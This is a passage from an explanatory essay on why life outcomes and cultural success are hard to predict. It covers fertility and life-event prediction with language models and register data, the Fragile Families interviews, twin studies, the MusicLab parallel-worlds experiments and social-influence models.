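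The same review reports a few models with an AUC above 0.97 and treats those scores as signs of faulty design, because a third to a half of infertility and early pregnancy loss has no known explanation. A rough estimate of how predictable an outcome can be helps readers recognize results that are too good to be true.

In other respects the simulated ceiling is probably too high. Simulated people know what they want, agree with their partners, never change their minds and never break up. A model given their plans, age and partnership scores at least 0.86, while a model given only real people's plans scored 0.64. Adding age and partnership would narrow the gap, but much of it must come from real people being less settled than simulated ones.

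### Lives written as text

The input to the language model in PreFer was a "book of life", a plain-English account of a person's register records. *The Book of Life approach* (Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents software that generates these accounts. A few sentences can describe a man who lives with his parents until 19, moves to another city alone, returns after six months and moves in with a girlfriend. A table with one row per person needs a column for every possible move and housemate, and more columns for the girlfriend's own history. Researchers therefore simplify the data and lose information they can't recover.

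A second advantage of text is that a language model has already been trained on a great deal of writing about jobs, towns and marriages, whereas a network trained on codes has to learn everything from scratch. Verhagen and colleagues produced more than 100 million books of about three pages each, covering 4 million people. They acknowledge that registers contain no information about what people think or feel and little about what they do illegally, and that there is so far little evidence that the method works.

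The score of 0.57 in PreFer is weaker evidence than it appears, because each book included a short phrase giving a boosted-tree model's estimate of the probability of having a child. The team attributes its score mainly to that phrase, and books without it did worse in the team's own tests. The language model may also have used such hints poorly. When the books quoted the winning model's probabilities, the score was 0.50, although those probabilities alone had scored 0.59.

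This was a weak test of what language models can do. The team used a small open model from 2024, with 8 billion parameters, because the secure system that holds the registers has no internet connection and offers limited computing time. The strongest commercial models have never been used on these data. Salganik (2026) described ongoing work to train a language model on millions of these books in *Life trajectories and life chances*, a seminar at Oxford.

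The strongest evidence in favour of language models comes from Germany. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote out the lives of about 65,000 members of a household panel as lists of events, such as finishing school, changing jobs, marrying or receiving a diagnosis. They trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on 18 tasks. The main task was to predict the next event in a person's life, and their age when it happened, from the events up to a random point.

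LifeSentence predicted both the type of event and the age correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best alternative, a boosted-tree model. For the type of event alone, the scores were 61.6% and 58.2%, so nearly all the improvement was in timing. When the event was right, the age was also right 57% of the time for LifeSentence and 26% for the boosted-tree model. This difference looks large because only exact ages counted as correct. The average error in timing was 1.15 years for LifeSentence and 1.78 for the boosted-tree model, a difference of under eight months.

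Pretraining seems to have helped. A transformer that Liu and colleagues trained from scratch on the same panel predicted the right event only 50.4% of the time, worse than logistic regression. LifeSentence also did better than the other models over longer periods. When the task was to list all events up to a given year, its list had an overlap of 0.56 with the real one (types of event on both lists, divided by types on either), compared with 0.44 for the next-best model. When a person's next event was death, LifeSentence predicted this 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the next-best model. When it missed a death, it nearly always predicted an illness instead.

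But predicting the next event is easier than most predictions an adviser would want. The task assumes that something will happen, and some events are easy to predict from the one before. The start of military service, for example, is almost always followed by its end. A person choosing a career or a place to live wants to know whether something will happen at all within a certain time. When LifeSentence was given a particular event that would occur and had to predict when, it was wrong by 4.2 years on average.

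Another new method keeps the data in a table but makes predictions with a tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN. Developers train these models in advance on many prediction problems so that they can handle a new table with little or no further training. This should suit surveys, which have few people and many variables. Cantrell and colleagues think such a model might improve on their results for the Fragile Families data, but nobody had tried it when they wrote in October 2026. The review of fertility treatment likewise found no peer-reviewed test of these models for predicting live births.

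### Longer horizons and other countries

A birth within three years and the next event in a life are both fairly near in time. Predicting further ahead, from childhood or early adulthood, is harder. *Rags or Riches* (Hastings and Parolin, 2026) predicted how adults fared from their circumstances as children in the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia and South Korea. R² was 0.35 at best and often much lower, according to a conference abstract of the paper.

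Education was more predictable than economic outcomes. Where adults ended up was also easier to predict than how far they had risen or fallen compared with their parents. Upward mobility was the hardest outcome to predict in every country. Household income in the Fragile Families data followed the same pattern.

How predictable an outcome is depends partly on the society. Poverty was far more predictable in the United States than elsewhere, and reaching the top tenth was most predictable in Germany. A model will predict poverty well if poor children nearly always become poor adults, which few people would consider good. When Hastings and Parolin added race, wealth, a parent's imprisonment and other variables for the United States, the predictions improved only slightly.

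Length of life is even harder to predict. In *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, Breen and Seltzer used 1940 census records to predict age at death for 121,000 American men born in 1910. The men were 29 or 30 at the time of the census, and all of them died between 65 and 95. The best model combined seven algorithms and explained 1.3% of the variation in age at death, which reduces the typical error by less than 1%. Nearly all its predictions were between 76 and 82. At 65, men with a college degree could expect to live almost three years longer than men with only elementary schooling, but within each group the earliest and latest deaths were at least 25 years apart.

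The results differ from life2vec's largely because the two studies were designed differently. A model that predicts who in a group aged 35 to 65 will die in the next four years gets much of its accuracy from the fact that older people die sooner. Breen and Seltzer removed this advantage by studying men of the same age. They also had no medical records and had to predict deaths at least 35 years ahead. life2vec had recent diagnoses and did better among younger people than older ones, so it must have used more than age. Its success shows that death is somewhat predictable when it is near and an illness is already on record, but not that anyone could predict how long a healthy man of 30 will live.

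Comparing twins can show how well a perfect model could predict lives from the circumstances of birth. Salganik described work in progress on 200,000 pairs of Dutch twins, who share a family, a neighbourhood and a date of birth, whether or not anyone recorded the details. A model that uses only what twins share must make the same prediction for both. Suppose twins' incomes have a correlation of 0.4, and nothing but their shared circumstances links the two incomes. Those circumstances then account for 40% of the variation in income, and no model that uses only them can achieve an R² above 0.4, however much data it has. The limit would be lower if twins also influenced each other, for example by joining the same firm.

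### Which data help

Recent facts closely tied to the outcome help most. In PreFer, questions about plans added 0.11 to the F1 score of the best survey model. Going from under 2,000 people to 4 million added 0.09 to the best register model, with most of the gain coming within the first 100,000. Changing the type of model added nothing there, while in the German panel a language model improved predictions of when events would happen far more than predictions of what would happen. An adviser can easily ask clients about their plans, but the clients already know them, and a forecast built on those plans is least informative about people whose lives will depart from what they expect.

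## Why do similar people end up with different lives?

A model's score measures its error but doesn't explain what happened to the people whose outcomes it predicted badly. Lundberg and colleagues returned to some families in the Fragile Families study to learn why children who looked much alike in the survey at age 9 had such different grades at 15. Sixteen researchers conducted 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families, speaking separately with the young adults and with the parents or other caregivers who had raised them.

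### How the researchers chose the families

The researchers mainly wanted children whose grades were far from those predicted by the model that won the contest for grades. They considered only families whose data had not been used to train the model. In each of three cities, they divided the children into three equal groups by predicted grade. From each group they took the child who had beaten the prediction by the most and the child who had fallen furthest short of it. They then drew three more at random from the rest of the group, one each from those with low, middling and high grades relative to the prediction. This gave 45 families, 18 of which were extreme cases. Seven families didn't take part, and the researchers replaced two of them.

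The better-predicted children served as a comparison. Without them, researchers might have blamed each bad grade on whatever misfortune came up in the interview, even if children with ordinary grades had been through the same thing.

Two researchers attended each interview. The one who led it knew neither the child's predicted grade nor the real one. The other knew both and could ask further questions at the end. Lundberg and colleagues explain in the appendix to their 2023 version that they wanted to avoid a circular design. An interviewer who knows that a child did badly can keep probing until a reason turns up, and a reason found that way doesn't help predict grades that are still unknown. The families did know how school had gone, and people looking back on a bad year may settle on a cause that seemed less important at the time.

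### What the survey missed

Lundberg and colleagues classify irreducible error, the error that remains even with the best possible prediction rule for the recorded data, by why the information was missing. Some of it did not exist yet when the children were 9. Charles (a pseudonym) went to an online school and mostly did well, working in the family dining room under his parents' supervision. But in the term covered by the survey, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and he said he got As in every later year.

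Bella's parents had married soon after her birth, and both had steady jobs. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports that her predicted grade average was 3.06 and her actual one was 1.50. After the survey at age 9, her father died and her mother became depressed. Bella began getting into fights, struggled in class and eventually dropped out. The evidence about causes is better for Charles, because his grades recovered once he was back upstairs. Nobody can reverse the death of Bella's father to see whether she would recover too, and many children lose a parent without leaving school.

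Other facts already existed by age 9, but nobody had recorded them. When Lola was small, her mother was involved in illegal activities, and an elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that let her enrol in a better school, and later they converted their basement so that she and her mother could move in. Lola's grade average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04.

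The survey recorded some things too coarsely. Nine-year-olds chose one of four answers to describe how close they felt to their mothers, and Hennessey chose the lowest, "not very close". In her interview she described a mother who ignored her when she needed help, fought with her physically and sometimes threw her out of the house. On this question, the model's data did not distinguish her from other children who gave the same answer. The model predicted 2.71, and she reported 1.25. Some of this conflict may have happened after she turned 9, in which case later events caused part of the error.

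The interviews did not reveal a small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Some arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose 2% of children have a helper like Lola's neighbour, who raises their grades by 0.7 points. If p is the share of children with the helper and d is the effect, the helper accounts for p(1 − p)d² of the variance in grades. The standard deviation of grades is about 0.65, so the share of the variance is

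0.02 × 0.98 × 0.7² / 0.65² ≈ 0.02

Recording this fact perfectly would raise the best R² from 0.19 to about 0.21. Explaining everything the model missed would take about 35 unrelated facts, each improving the prediction by this much. The interviewers heard of other such facts that hardly anyone would think to put in a questionnaire. A wealthy family from another state had mentored one boy, and a landlord had built a basement gym for another, who loved fitness.

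### Why longer questionnaires might not help

Asking more questions about each person reduces irreducible error, but the model then has to learn how more features relate to the outcome from the same number of people. Even if all 12,942 features were yes-or-no answers, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A model therefore can't look up what happened to children exactly like the one whose outcome it is predicting, and has to generalise from children who are similar in only some ways.

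An expert could simplify the problem by choosing which features to use. Lundberg and colleagues imagine one who keeps only 1,000 and assumes that they affect the outcome singly or in pairs. The expert would still have to estimate 500,500 effects (1,000 single and 499,500 paired) from 2,121 families. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone knows enough about the life course to narrow the features to a handful.

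Rare facts are especially hard to learn from. Suppose a certain kind of helper raises grades by 0.7 points, but only one child in 200 has one. About six of the 1,165 children with known grades would have such a helper, and the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 0.24. That would be fairly solid evidence if this were the only variable tested, but among 12,942 irrelevant variables, roughly 50 would show a link at least that strong by luck, and the model could not separate the real effect from those.

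The interviews can't show how much of the total error is learning error and how much is irreducible, and Lundberg and colleagues don't estimate it. They expect predictions from long-running surveys to have low accuracy as a rule. The exceptions they allow for are outcomes whose earlier values are a good guide to later ones, and predictions over very short horizons, such as a day.

### Luck in the life course

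Most people would call Charles's basement and Bella's loss bad luck. Sociologists have recently started to study this kind of luck directly. Prediction studies have had poor results, and unexpected events are a likely cause. *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course* (Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues, 2026) connects these results with a much larger literature, which contains thousands of estimates of how particular random events affect people.

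Such estimates give the effect of an event on the people it affects, which is d in the formula above, but the event's contribution to differences between people also depends on how common it is. A rare accident can ruin a household's finances and still explain very little of the overall differences in wealth.

How far similar lives diverge also depends on whether the effects of luck last. *Luck and Success in Millions of Life Courses* (Van de Rijt, 2025) describes research that pairs people who had led similar lives until one of them got lucky, then follows both incomes to see whether they keep moving apart, as they would if each success made the next one easier. The data cover thousands of Americans and millions of Swedes. If the gap keeps growing, a small accident at 20 could matter a great deal by 50, and long-range forecasts would be nearly hopeless. If the effects fade, as they did for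 Charles, a forecast that looks wrong one year may look right a few years later.

### Twins who turn out differently

Identical twins raised together have the same genes, parents and home, and usually the same school. If they turn out differently, the cause must be something they don't share, unless the difference is a measurement error. Behavioural geneticists call everything in this category "nonshared environment". The name is misleading because the category includes events that happen to both twins but affect them differently, and even biological accidents inside the body. It accounts for at least half of the variation between people in mental health and behaviour problems, according to *Nonshared environment* (Plomin, 2024).

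In 1987 Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels asked why children in the same family are so different. They hoped to find systematic causes, such as parents who treat one child more warmly than the other. They also mentioned the "gloomy prospect" that the important causes might be accidents, illnesses and other unsystematic events, which would be a dead end for research. In the interview *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, Turkheimer recalls that Plomin raised this possibility to dismiss it.

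*Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (Turkheimer, 2000) cites a review of 43 studies in which measured differences between siblings' surroundings typically explained less than 2% of the variation in how the siblings turned out. Turkheimer concluded that the gloomy prospect was true. Plomin now takes it seriously too. He cites a study of 4,000 pairs of twins in which parents' reports on the children's surroundings, from preschool to adolescence, predicted only 0.2% of the nonshared variation in behaviour problems at age 21.

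Turkheimer thinks siblings turn out differently mainly because ordinary events have unsystematic effects, rather than because rare events happen to one sibling and not the other. What an event does to a person depends on everything that came before, so a divorce might crush one twin and relieve the other. *Why life outcomes are hard to predict* (Liou, Bailey and colleagues, 2023) likewise lists complex interactions between people and their surroundings among the reasons for poor predictions. If this is right, a researcher who records every divorce will still find only a weak average effect, and a slightly different one in each study.

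Interviews with twins support this to some extent. In *Towards a Greater Understanding of the Role of the Environment*, Marzecki, Widanaralalage and colleagues (2025) found seven studies in which researchers had interviewed identical twins about their differences. One covered 56 pairs whose exam results at 16 were at least two grades apart in some subject. The twins mentioned undramatic influences such as teachers, ability groups, effort and interest. Another study covered pairs in which only one twin had suffered from major depression. Just one pair traced the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident, and even its effect was indirect. The injury affected the twin's thinking, which limited their education and then their career, and the resulting money troubles contributed to the depression.

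Compared with these studies, the interviews by Lundberg and colleagues may overstate the importance of big events, because the researchers chose the children with the largest prediction errors. A death in the family might explain several of the largest errors but very little of the typical error.

Plomin reports that nonshared effects in adulthood correlate at about 0.5 over five years, so some differences between twins persist while new ones keep appearing. These figures are for personality and mental health. The pattern could be different for income, especially if having money makes it easier to earn more.

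### Chance or ignorance?

Plomin uses "random" to mean unpredictable, which covers both chance and ignorance. *Unequal Luck*, a preprint on education, treats the variation that a regression leaves unexplained as an indirect sign of good and bad luck. A sceptic can reply that this variation also includes measurement error, the effects of anything the researchers didn't ask about, and patterns the model didn't capture.

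Biology gives a rough idea of how much chance affects births. Nothing comparable exists for grades, so twins are the best available test, and the results support the sceptic. Eifler, Starr and Riemann (2019), in *The genetic and environmental effects on school grades in late childhood*, took grades from German school reports and adjusted them for age, sex and type of school. Identical twins' grade averages correlated at 0.85 at age 11 and 0.77 at age 17, so influences the twins didn't share, together with measurement error, account for only 15% to 23% of the variation. The best model in the Fragile Families Challenge left 81% of the variation in grades unexplained. If American teenagers resembled German ones, attributing all of that 81% to individual children's luck would overestimate the role of luck more than threefold.

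Twins can also share bad luck, such as the death of a father, so their similarity doesn't prove that anyone could have predicted their grades at age 9. Norwegian data suggest that shared luck is a small part of it. Eftedal, Eilertsen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond additive genetic effects*, compared relatives among 936,708 pupils who took national tests:

| Pairs of pupils | Correlation of 8th-grade test scores |
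|---|---|
| Identical twins | 0.86 |
| Fraternal twins | 0.49 |
| Other full siblings | 0.48 |
| Adopted siblings | 0.15 |

Adopted siblings share a home, the family's income and any misfortune that strikes the whole family, yet their scores are only weakly related. Fraternal twins are barely more alike than siblings of different ages, so going through school at the same time adds little to their resemblance. Most of the resemblance between identical twins must therefore come from their genes, which the Challenge data left out, and from how other people respond to the traits those genes influence. Genes don't explain all the resemblance between siblings, though, because Eftedal and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.13 between step-siblings, who share no biological parent. Their heritability estimate was 0.50 or 0.80, depending on which relatives they included.

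These figures don't transfer directly to the Challenge, because the Norwegian tests measure ability more than effort, and the Challenge studied poorer families and used self-reported grades. Even so, the gap is so large that for school performance the sceptic is probably right about most of what the models missed. But a few more survey questions wouldn't fill in what is missing. Turkheimer predicted in 2000 that researchers would rarely be able to build a consistent account of behaviour from individual genes, and knowing that a trait is heritable doesn't let anyone predict how a particular child will do.

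The case for chance is stronger for mental health. Twins differ more there, and three decades of searching have explained little of the difference, although measurement error makes the unexplained part look larger than it is. Animal research shows that differences can arise without any outside cause that researchers can identify. Plomin describes experiments on the Amazon molly, a fish that reproduces by cloning itself. Researchers raised genetically identical fish alone in identical tanks, and the fish still differed in how fast they swam on their first day. Those differences predicted their speed ten weeks later. A difference that nobody could have predicted before birth can therefore become useful for forecasting once someone can observe it.

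### What an adviser could find out

Later events are "unmeasurable", as Lundberg and colleagues call them, only for someone who has to make a prediction at age 9 and has no further contact with the family. An adviser who still sees the family when the child is 14 can learn that a child's father has died or that a boy now does his schoolwork in the basement. Charles's mother noticed that problem and easily corrected it by sending him back upstairs, a simple case of steering by feedback. The adviser still can't foresee such events, so the benefit of staying in contact depends on hearing about them early and knowing something that helps, and the interviews don't show what would have kept Bella in school.

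An adviser who asks open questions can also discover facts that no survey recorded, and can follow up an answer like "not very close" until the situation is clear. This works only if people are willing to talk. Hennessey remembered crying at school while the staff did not know what was wrong. She described her home life years later, to interviewers who had promised not to tell her mother what she said. An adviser who reports to parents or teachers might hear much less.

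These facts look more useful in hindsight than they would have been at the time. If advisers had learned, when Lola was six, that a neighbour was getting her ready for school because her mother was involved in something illegal, many would have lowered their expectations for her. The neighbour looks like a source of strength only because we now know that Lola got good grades.

For the same reason, talking to the client does little to reduce learning error. Each new detail makes the person less like anyone in the data, and the adviser has to judge what it means from general knowledge. Shortening the forecast helps more. Lundberg and colleagues expect prediction to work better when a recent value of the outcome is available and the horizon is short, and an adviser who uses last term's grades to predict next term's has both advantages. Charles's basement term would still have surprised that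 adviser, but the next forecast could have taken that term's grades into account.

Even an adviser who saw the client every week couldn't foresee the effects of some causes. Biological accidents may leave no visible sign until they affect behaviour. If Turkheimer is right about ordinary events, an adviser who hears of a divorce on the day it happens still can't tell which of two twins will take it badly until they react.

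## Why is it hard to predict which songs become hits?

The chance events that lead similar people to make different choices mostly cancel out in a large group, so two large groups of similar listeners who choose songs in private will produce much the same chart. If the listeners can see what others have chosen, the two groups may end up with different hits.

Nobody can check whether a hit would succeed again under the same conditions, because a real market runs only once. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. They may have misjudged it, or it may have been one of many books that could have become hits, and sales figures can't show which is true. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by building a small online music market and running several copies of it side by side.

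### Eight worlds with the same songs

The site, called MusicLab, offered free songs by 48 little-known bands. The researchers had excluded bands with a large following, and a student-radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the rest. Visitors, mostly young Americans from a website for teenagers, picked a song from a menu, listened to it and rated it from one to five stars, after which they could download it. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part. The median participant listened to one song and downloaded none.

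The site sent a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, where the menu showed only the names of bands and songs. It divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where the menu also showed how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and the visitors didn't know that other worlds existed. The worlds therefore differed only in who happened to arrive and when.

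The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. The first version, which had the weaker social influence, showed the songs in a grid, in a new random order for each visitor. The second showed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. With the grid, visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to the song that was most popular at the time, and about a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. With the ranked list, those chances were almost 50% and about 5%. Some of the list's stronger effect may come from position, since people tend to click on the top of any list, but real charts also put the most popular songs first.

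### Quality, inequality and unpredictability

Salganik and colleagues defined a song's quality as its share of all downloads in the independent condition. This share measures what these visitors liked when they couldn't see what others had downloaded, and it may have little to do with musical merit.

They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes. If mᵢ is the market share of song i and S is the number of songs, then

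G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

This is 0 if every song has the same share, and close to 1 if a single song gets all the downloads.

A song's unpredictability is the average difference between its market shares in two worlds, over all 28 pairs of worlds. A song with 2% of the downloads in one world and 6% in another has a difference of 0.04 for that pair. The unpredictability of the whole market, U, is the average over the 48 songs. For comparison, the researchers randomly split the independent visitors into two halves, measured the differences between the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times.

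The Gini coefficients in the table come from Salganik and Watts (2009), *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*. The approximate values of U come from Borghesi and Bouchaud, *Of Songs and Men*. In *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market*, Ormerod and Glass (2009) calculated the winners' shares from the public data.

| | No counts shown | Counts, random order | Counts, ranked list |
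|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.19 and 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability (U) | 0.0045 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Share of the top song | 4 to 5% | 5 to 10% | 13 to 19% |

Every world with a ranked list was more unequal than any world with a grid. Salganik and Watts compare the difference to the gap in income inequality between France or Spain and Nigeria or Peru.

The values of U look tiny because an average song has a share of only 1/48, or 0.021. In the ranked worlds, a song's share typically differed between two worlds by more than 60% of that average. Even without any influence, two groups with identical tastes that each made 1,000 downloads would differ by about 0.005 by chance, and the independent visitors differed by about this much. The increase from no influence to either kind of influence is statistically clear. The further increase of about 50% from the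 grid to the ranked list is less certain, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

Quality still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything else could happen. The best songs' market share was the hardest to predict, because they might win by a wide margin or do only fairly well. Rank varied most for the songs in the middle. It would therefore have been easier to predict which songs would flop than which would become hits.

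Averages over many worlds were much steadier. A song's average rank across the eight grid worlds correlated at 0.93 with its average rank across the eight ranked worlds. Someone who knew the songs well could have predicted how each would do on average, but a real market produces only one result. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common feature of systems whose parts interact. Interaction can amplify or damp a small disturbance, so researchers can find the statistical pattern of responses even when they can't predict any single one.

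Salganik and colleagues call the unpredictability inherent because knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove it. Predicting the winner would have required knowing exactly who would arrive, in what order and with what tastes, which no record company knows.

### A different audience

Teenagers may be unusually likely to copy others, so Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked version with 2,930 people recruited mainly from an earlier, unrelated study. These participants were older and more international than the teenagers, and more of them were men. They liked the songs less but listened to about twice as many. Again, success was more unequal and less predictable when people could see the counts. Success seemed more predictable than it had been among the teenagers, perhaps because people who sample more songs are less likely to overlook a good one, but this comparison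 is weak because the new experiment had only two worlds with social influence.

The new audience, which was older, favored different songs. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight ranked worlds. With the new audience, it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other.

Salganik and Watts then asked how well an executive could have forecast the market shares in a ranked world. Giving every song the same share would have put about 39% of the downloads on the wrong songs. Using the shares from the independent condition, the equivalent of perfect market research, would have put about 33% on the wrong songs, which reduces the error by only 16%. In the new audience, the same method reduced the error by 38%. Using results from a world with social influence in one audience to forecast the other was almost useless, reducing the error by 2% in one direction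 and increasing it by 3% in the other.

The 16% probably understates what market research could achieve. Social influence widens the lead of the best songs, so an executive who knew this could raise the forecasts for the favourites instead of copying their shares from the independent condition. But even with that adjustment, the executive could not have predicted which of several good songs would win.

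### How early luck becomes permanent

Identical markets can end up with very different download shares, as in this simple example. Two equally good songs, A and B, start with one download each. Every newcomer downloads one of them, and the probability of choosing A equals A's share of the downloads so far.

The first newcomer is equally likely to choose A or B. If she chooses A, it has two of the three downloads, so the second newcomer chooses A with probability 2/3. The chance that both choose A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both choose B is also 1/3. That leaves a 1/3 chance that they choose different songs, so the three possible results are equally likely.

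The same is true for any number of newcomers. Take one particular sequence in which k of n newcomers choose A. Its probability is

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

The choices of A contribute the numerators 1, 2, ..., k, the choices of B contribute 1, 2, ..., n − k, and the denominators run from 2 to n + 1, so each sequence with k choices of A has probability k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!. There are n! / (k! (n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability that A gains k downloads is 1/(n + 1), whatever the value of k. After 99 newcomers, A is exactly as likely to have gained 3 downloads as 50 or 96.

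Yet in each run, A's share approaches a fixed value. Once the market has 1,000 downloads, one more changes the share by less than 0.1 percentage points. The share doesn't tend to return to 50%, because a song with 73% of past downloads gets, on average, 73% of new ones. Before the run starts, every long-run share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If the newcomers had ignored one another and chosen at random, A's share would have approached 50% in every run.

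The outcome of this process, known as cumulative advantage, is impossible to predict at first but soon becomes easy to predict. Before the first newcomer arrives, the best forecast of A's final share is a half, with an R² of 0. After watching n newcomers, a forecaster can achieve an R² of n/(n + 2), which is 0.5 after two newcomers and 0.83 after ten.

Ormerod and Glass found something similar in the MusicLab data. They waited until the mean number of downloads per song was 10% above the median, a sign that a few songs were pulling ahead, and then predicted that the leading song would win. In the ranked worlds, this point came after about 4% to 6% of all downloads. The prediction was correct in four of the eight worlds, and in three others the eventual winner was one of three or four songs tied for the lead. In the later experiment, the rule picked the winner in one of two worlds. *Predictability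 and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod, 2009) reports a 90% success rate for nearly the same rule in ten ranked worlds. That is hard to reconcile with the world-by-world results, which show five outright successes in what appear to be the same ten.

Colbaugh and colleagues also tried to predict the final shares of the five most successful songs in each world. Shares after the first 15% of the market's history explained about 80% of the variation, while popularity in the independent condition explained less than half. Both figures would be lower for a real forecaster, because early downloads count towards the final total and nobody could have identified the top five in advance.

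### Does the better song win in the end?

Newcomers in the two-song example have no tastes of their own. Colbaugh and colleagues use a more general rule, in which the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = βπ + (1 − β)f

Here π is the probability that someone choosing alone would pick A, f is A's current share, and β is the weight people give to their own taste. Setting β to 0 gives the example above.

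Any β above 0 changes the long-run result, because new downloads then go to A at a rate between f and π. A's share therefore drifts towards π, and early luck eventually wears off. This may take a very long time, because the gap between f and π shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−β), where t is the total number of downloads. If β is 0.5, the gap halves when total downloads quadruple, but if β is 0.1, they must grow about a thousandfold to halve it.

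The most serious objection to the MusicLab results is that popularity usually comes back into line with quality, as Van de Rijt (2019) argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. He imagines an option that only 15% of people would choose on their own, but that 95% of the first arrivals happen to choose. If a second group of the same size goes halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them choose it. That is still a majority, but it lowers the overall share to 75%, so a smaller share of the next group chooses it, and the decline continues. The inferior option stays ahead for good only if its popularity leads newcomers to choose it at least as often as earlier people did.

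In most experiments, influence is weaker than that. Van de Rijt points to Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. When the others were unanimous, 37% of the judgements were wrong. When one other person answered correctly, only 9% were wrong. A false belief that only 37% of newcomers adopt, even when everyone else holds it, will not survive in a population. Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices. He first made the inferior option look popular, but the better option ended up firmly ahead in every trial.

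He reanalysed MusicLab, including a later experiment with falsified download counts, and found that mismatches between quality and popularity had largely disappeared and were still shrinking when the trials ended. Salganik and colleagues had concluded that more participants would probably not have changed their results much, because their measure of unpredictability had levelled off. Both could be right, because if β were 0.2, doubling the downloads in a world from 350 to 700 would reduce the gap by only 13%, which would be hard to see on a noisy graph.

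Borghesi and Bouchaud fitted a different model to the same data. In their model, unpredictability persists in a very large crowd only if social influence exceeds a threshold. They estimated the threshold at about 0.29, and social influence at 0.17 in the grid worlds and 0.30 in the ranked worlds. On these estimates, a large enough crowd would have removed the unpredictability in the grid worlds. The ranked worlds are too close to the threshold to tell whether it would have persisted there, especially since the threshold depends on assumptions about how tastes vary.

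*The marginal majority effect* (2024) shows that whether early luck lasts depends on how much an option gains merely from being slightly ahead. Suppose 45% of people would choose A on their own and 55% would choose B. If being in the lead adds 10 percentage points, 55% choose A whenever it leads, so it stays ahead. If being in the lead adds only 3 points, 48% choose A and it soon loses the lead. In experiments on matters of both fact and taste, the inferior option could keep its lead when the advantage of a small majority exceeded the difference in quality. When that advantage was smaller or absent, the crowd switched to the better option.

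Van de Rijt limits his argument to situations where people can easily find the less popular option and lose nothing by choosing it. Many markets don't meet these conditions. Shops stop stocking books that sell slowly, and people enjoy watching what their friends watch. A correction also takes time, and listeners may move on to new songs long before an overlooked one catches up.

### Political opinions

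The same kind of accident can decide which side a political party takes. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two experiments with parallel worlds. Participants gave their opinions on 20 unfamiliar statements about subjects such as robot lawyers and cryptocurrencies. The researchers chose these statements because neither party had a settled view of them. In eight of the ten worlds, but not the other two, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement.

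In the first experiment, seeing this information more than doubled the gap between the parties. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average difference in agreement rose from about 10 percentage points to 29. But which party favoured a statement was largely arbitrary. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more favourable in some worlds and Republicans in others. Across pairs of worlds, the parties swapped sides 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

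The party difference among the first ten people to answer correlated at 0.67 with the difference among everyone who answered later. The party difference in the worlds without influence predicted it less well, though the paper gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

The second experiment offered a $100 prize for predicting which party would agree. This weakened the influence, apparently because participants first had to think about why each party might hold a view. The worlds without influence then predicted the outcome better (0.69) than the first ten answers did (0.42). Changing what people think about before they choose can therefore make the same opinions much more predictable.

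Macy and colleagues looked for the self-correction that van de Rijt had described and found none, but their design made it unlikely. Participants saw only which party was ahead, not by how much, so a shrinking lead looked the same as a large one. If 60% of people go along with whichever side is ahead, that side will keep gaining more supporters than the other, however small its lead. Macy and colleagues defend the design as realistic because in everyday life people know roughly where the parties stand but not the percentages. This seems fair for political labels, but much less so for songs or products with exact sales figures. The experiment shows that arbitrary divisions can persist, but it provides little evidence about how many real divisions arose that way.

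### Outside the laboratory

Little was at stake in MusicLab, since downloads were free and a bad choice wasted only a few minutes. Nobody had heard of the bands, either. Salganik and colleagues expect influence to be stronger in real markets, where there are reviews, advertising and far more products than anyone can sample, and where friends talk to each other. But a famous singer's new album has an audience that already knows what it likes, and people may look harder before they spend money, both of which could weaken influence. We can't tell from the experiments which of these effects is larger.

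Social media provide evidence from real choices, but without parallel worlds to compare. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how often Twitter users would share a post. They used 852 million posts from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language sites. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

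Facts about the content, such as its subject, its source and the past success of the same link, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the person posting, such as the number of followers, raised it to almost 0.2. Adding the average number of shares that the person's earlier posts had received raised it to 0.42, or to 0.48 for posts with complete data. That average alone predicted almost as well as everything else combined. As with household income in the Fragile Families data, the best predictor of the outcome was its past value. An R² of 0.48 reduces the typical error by 28%.

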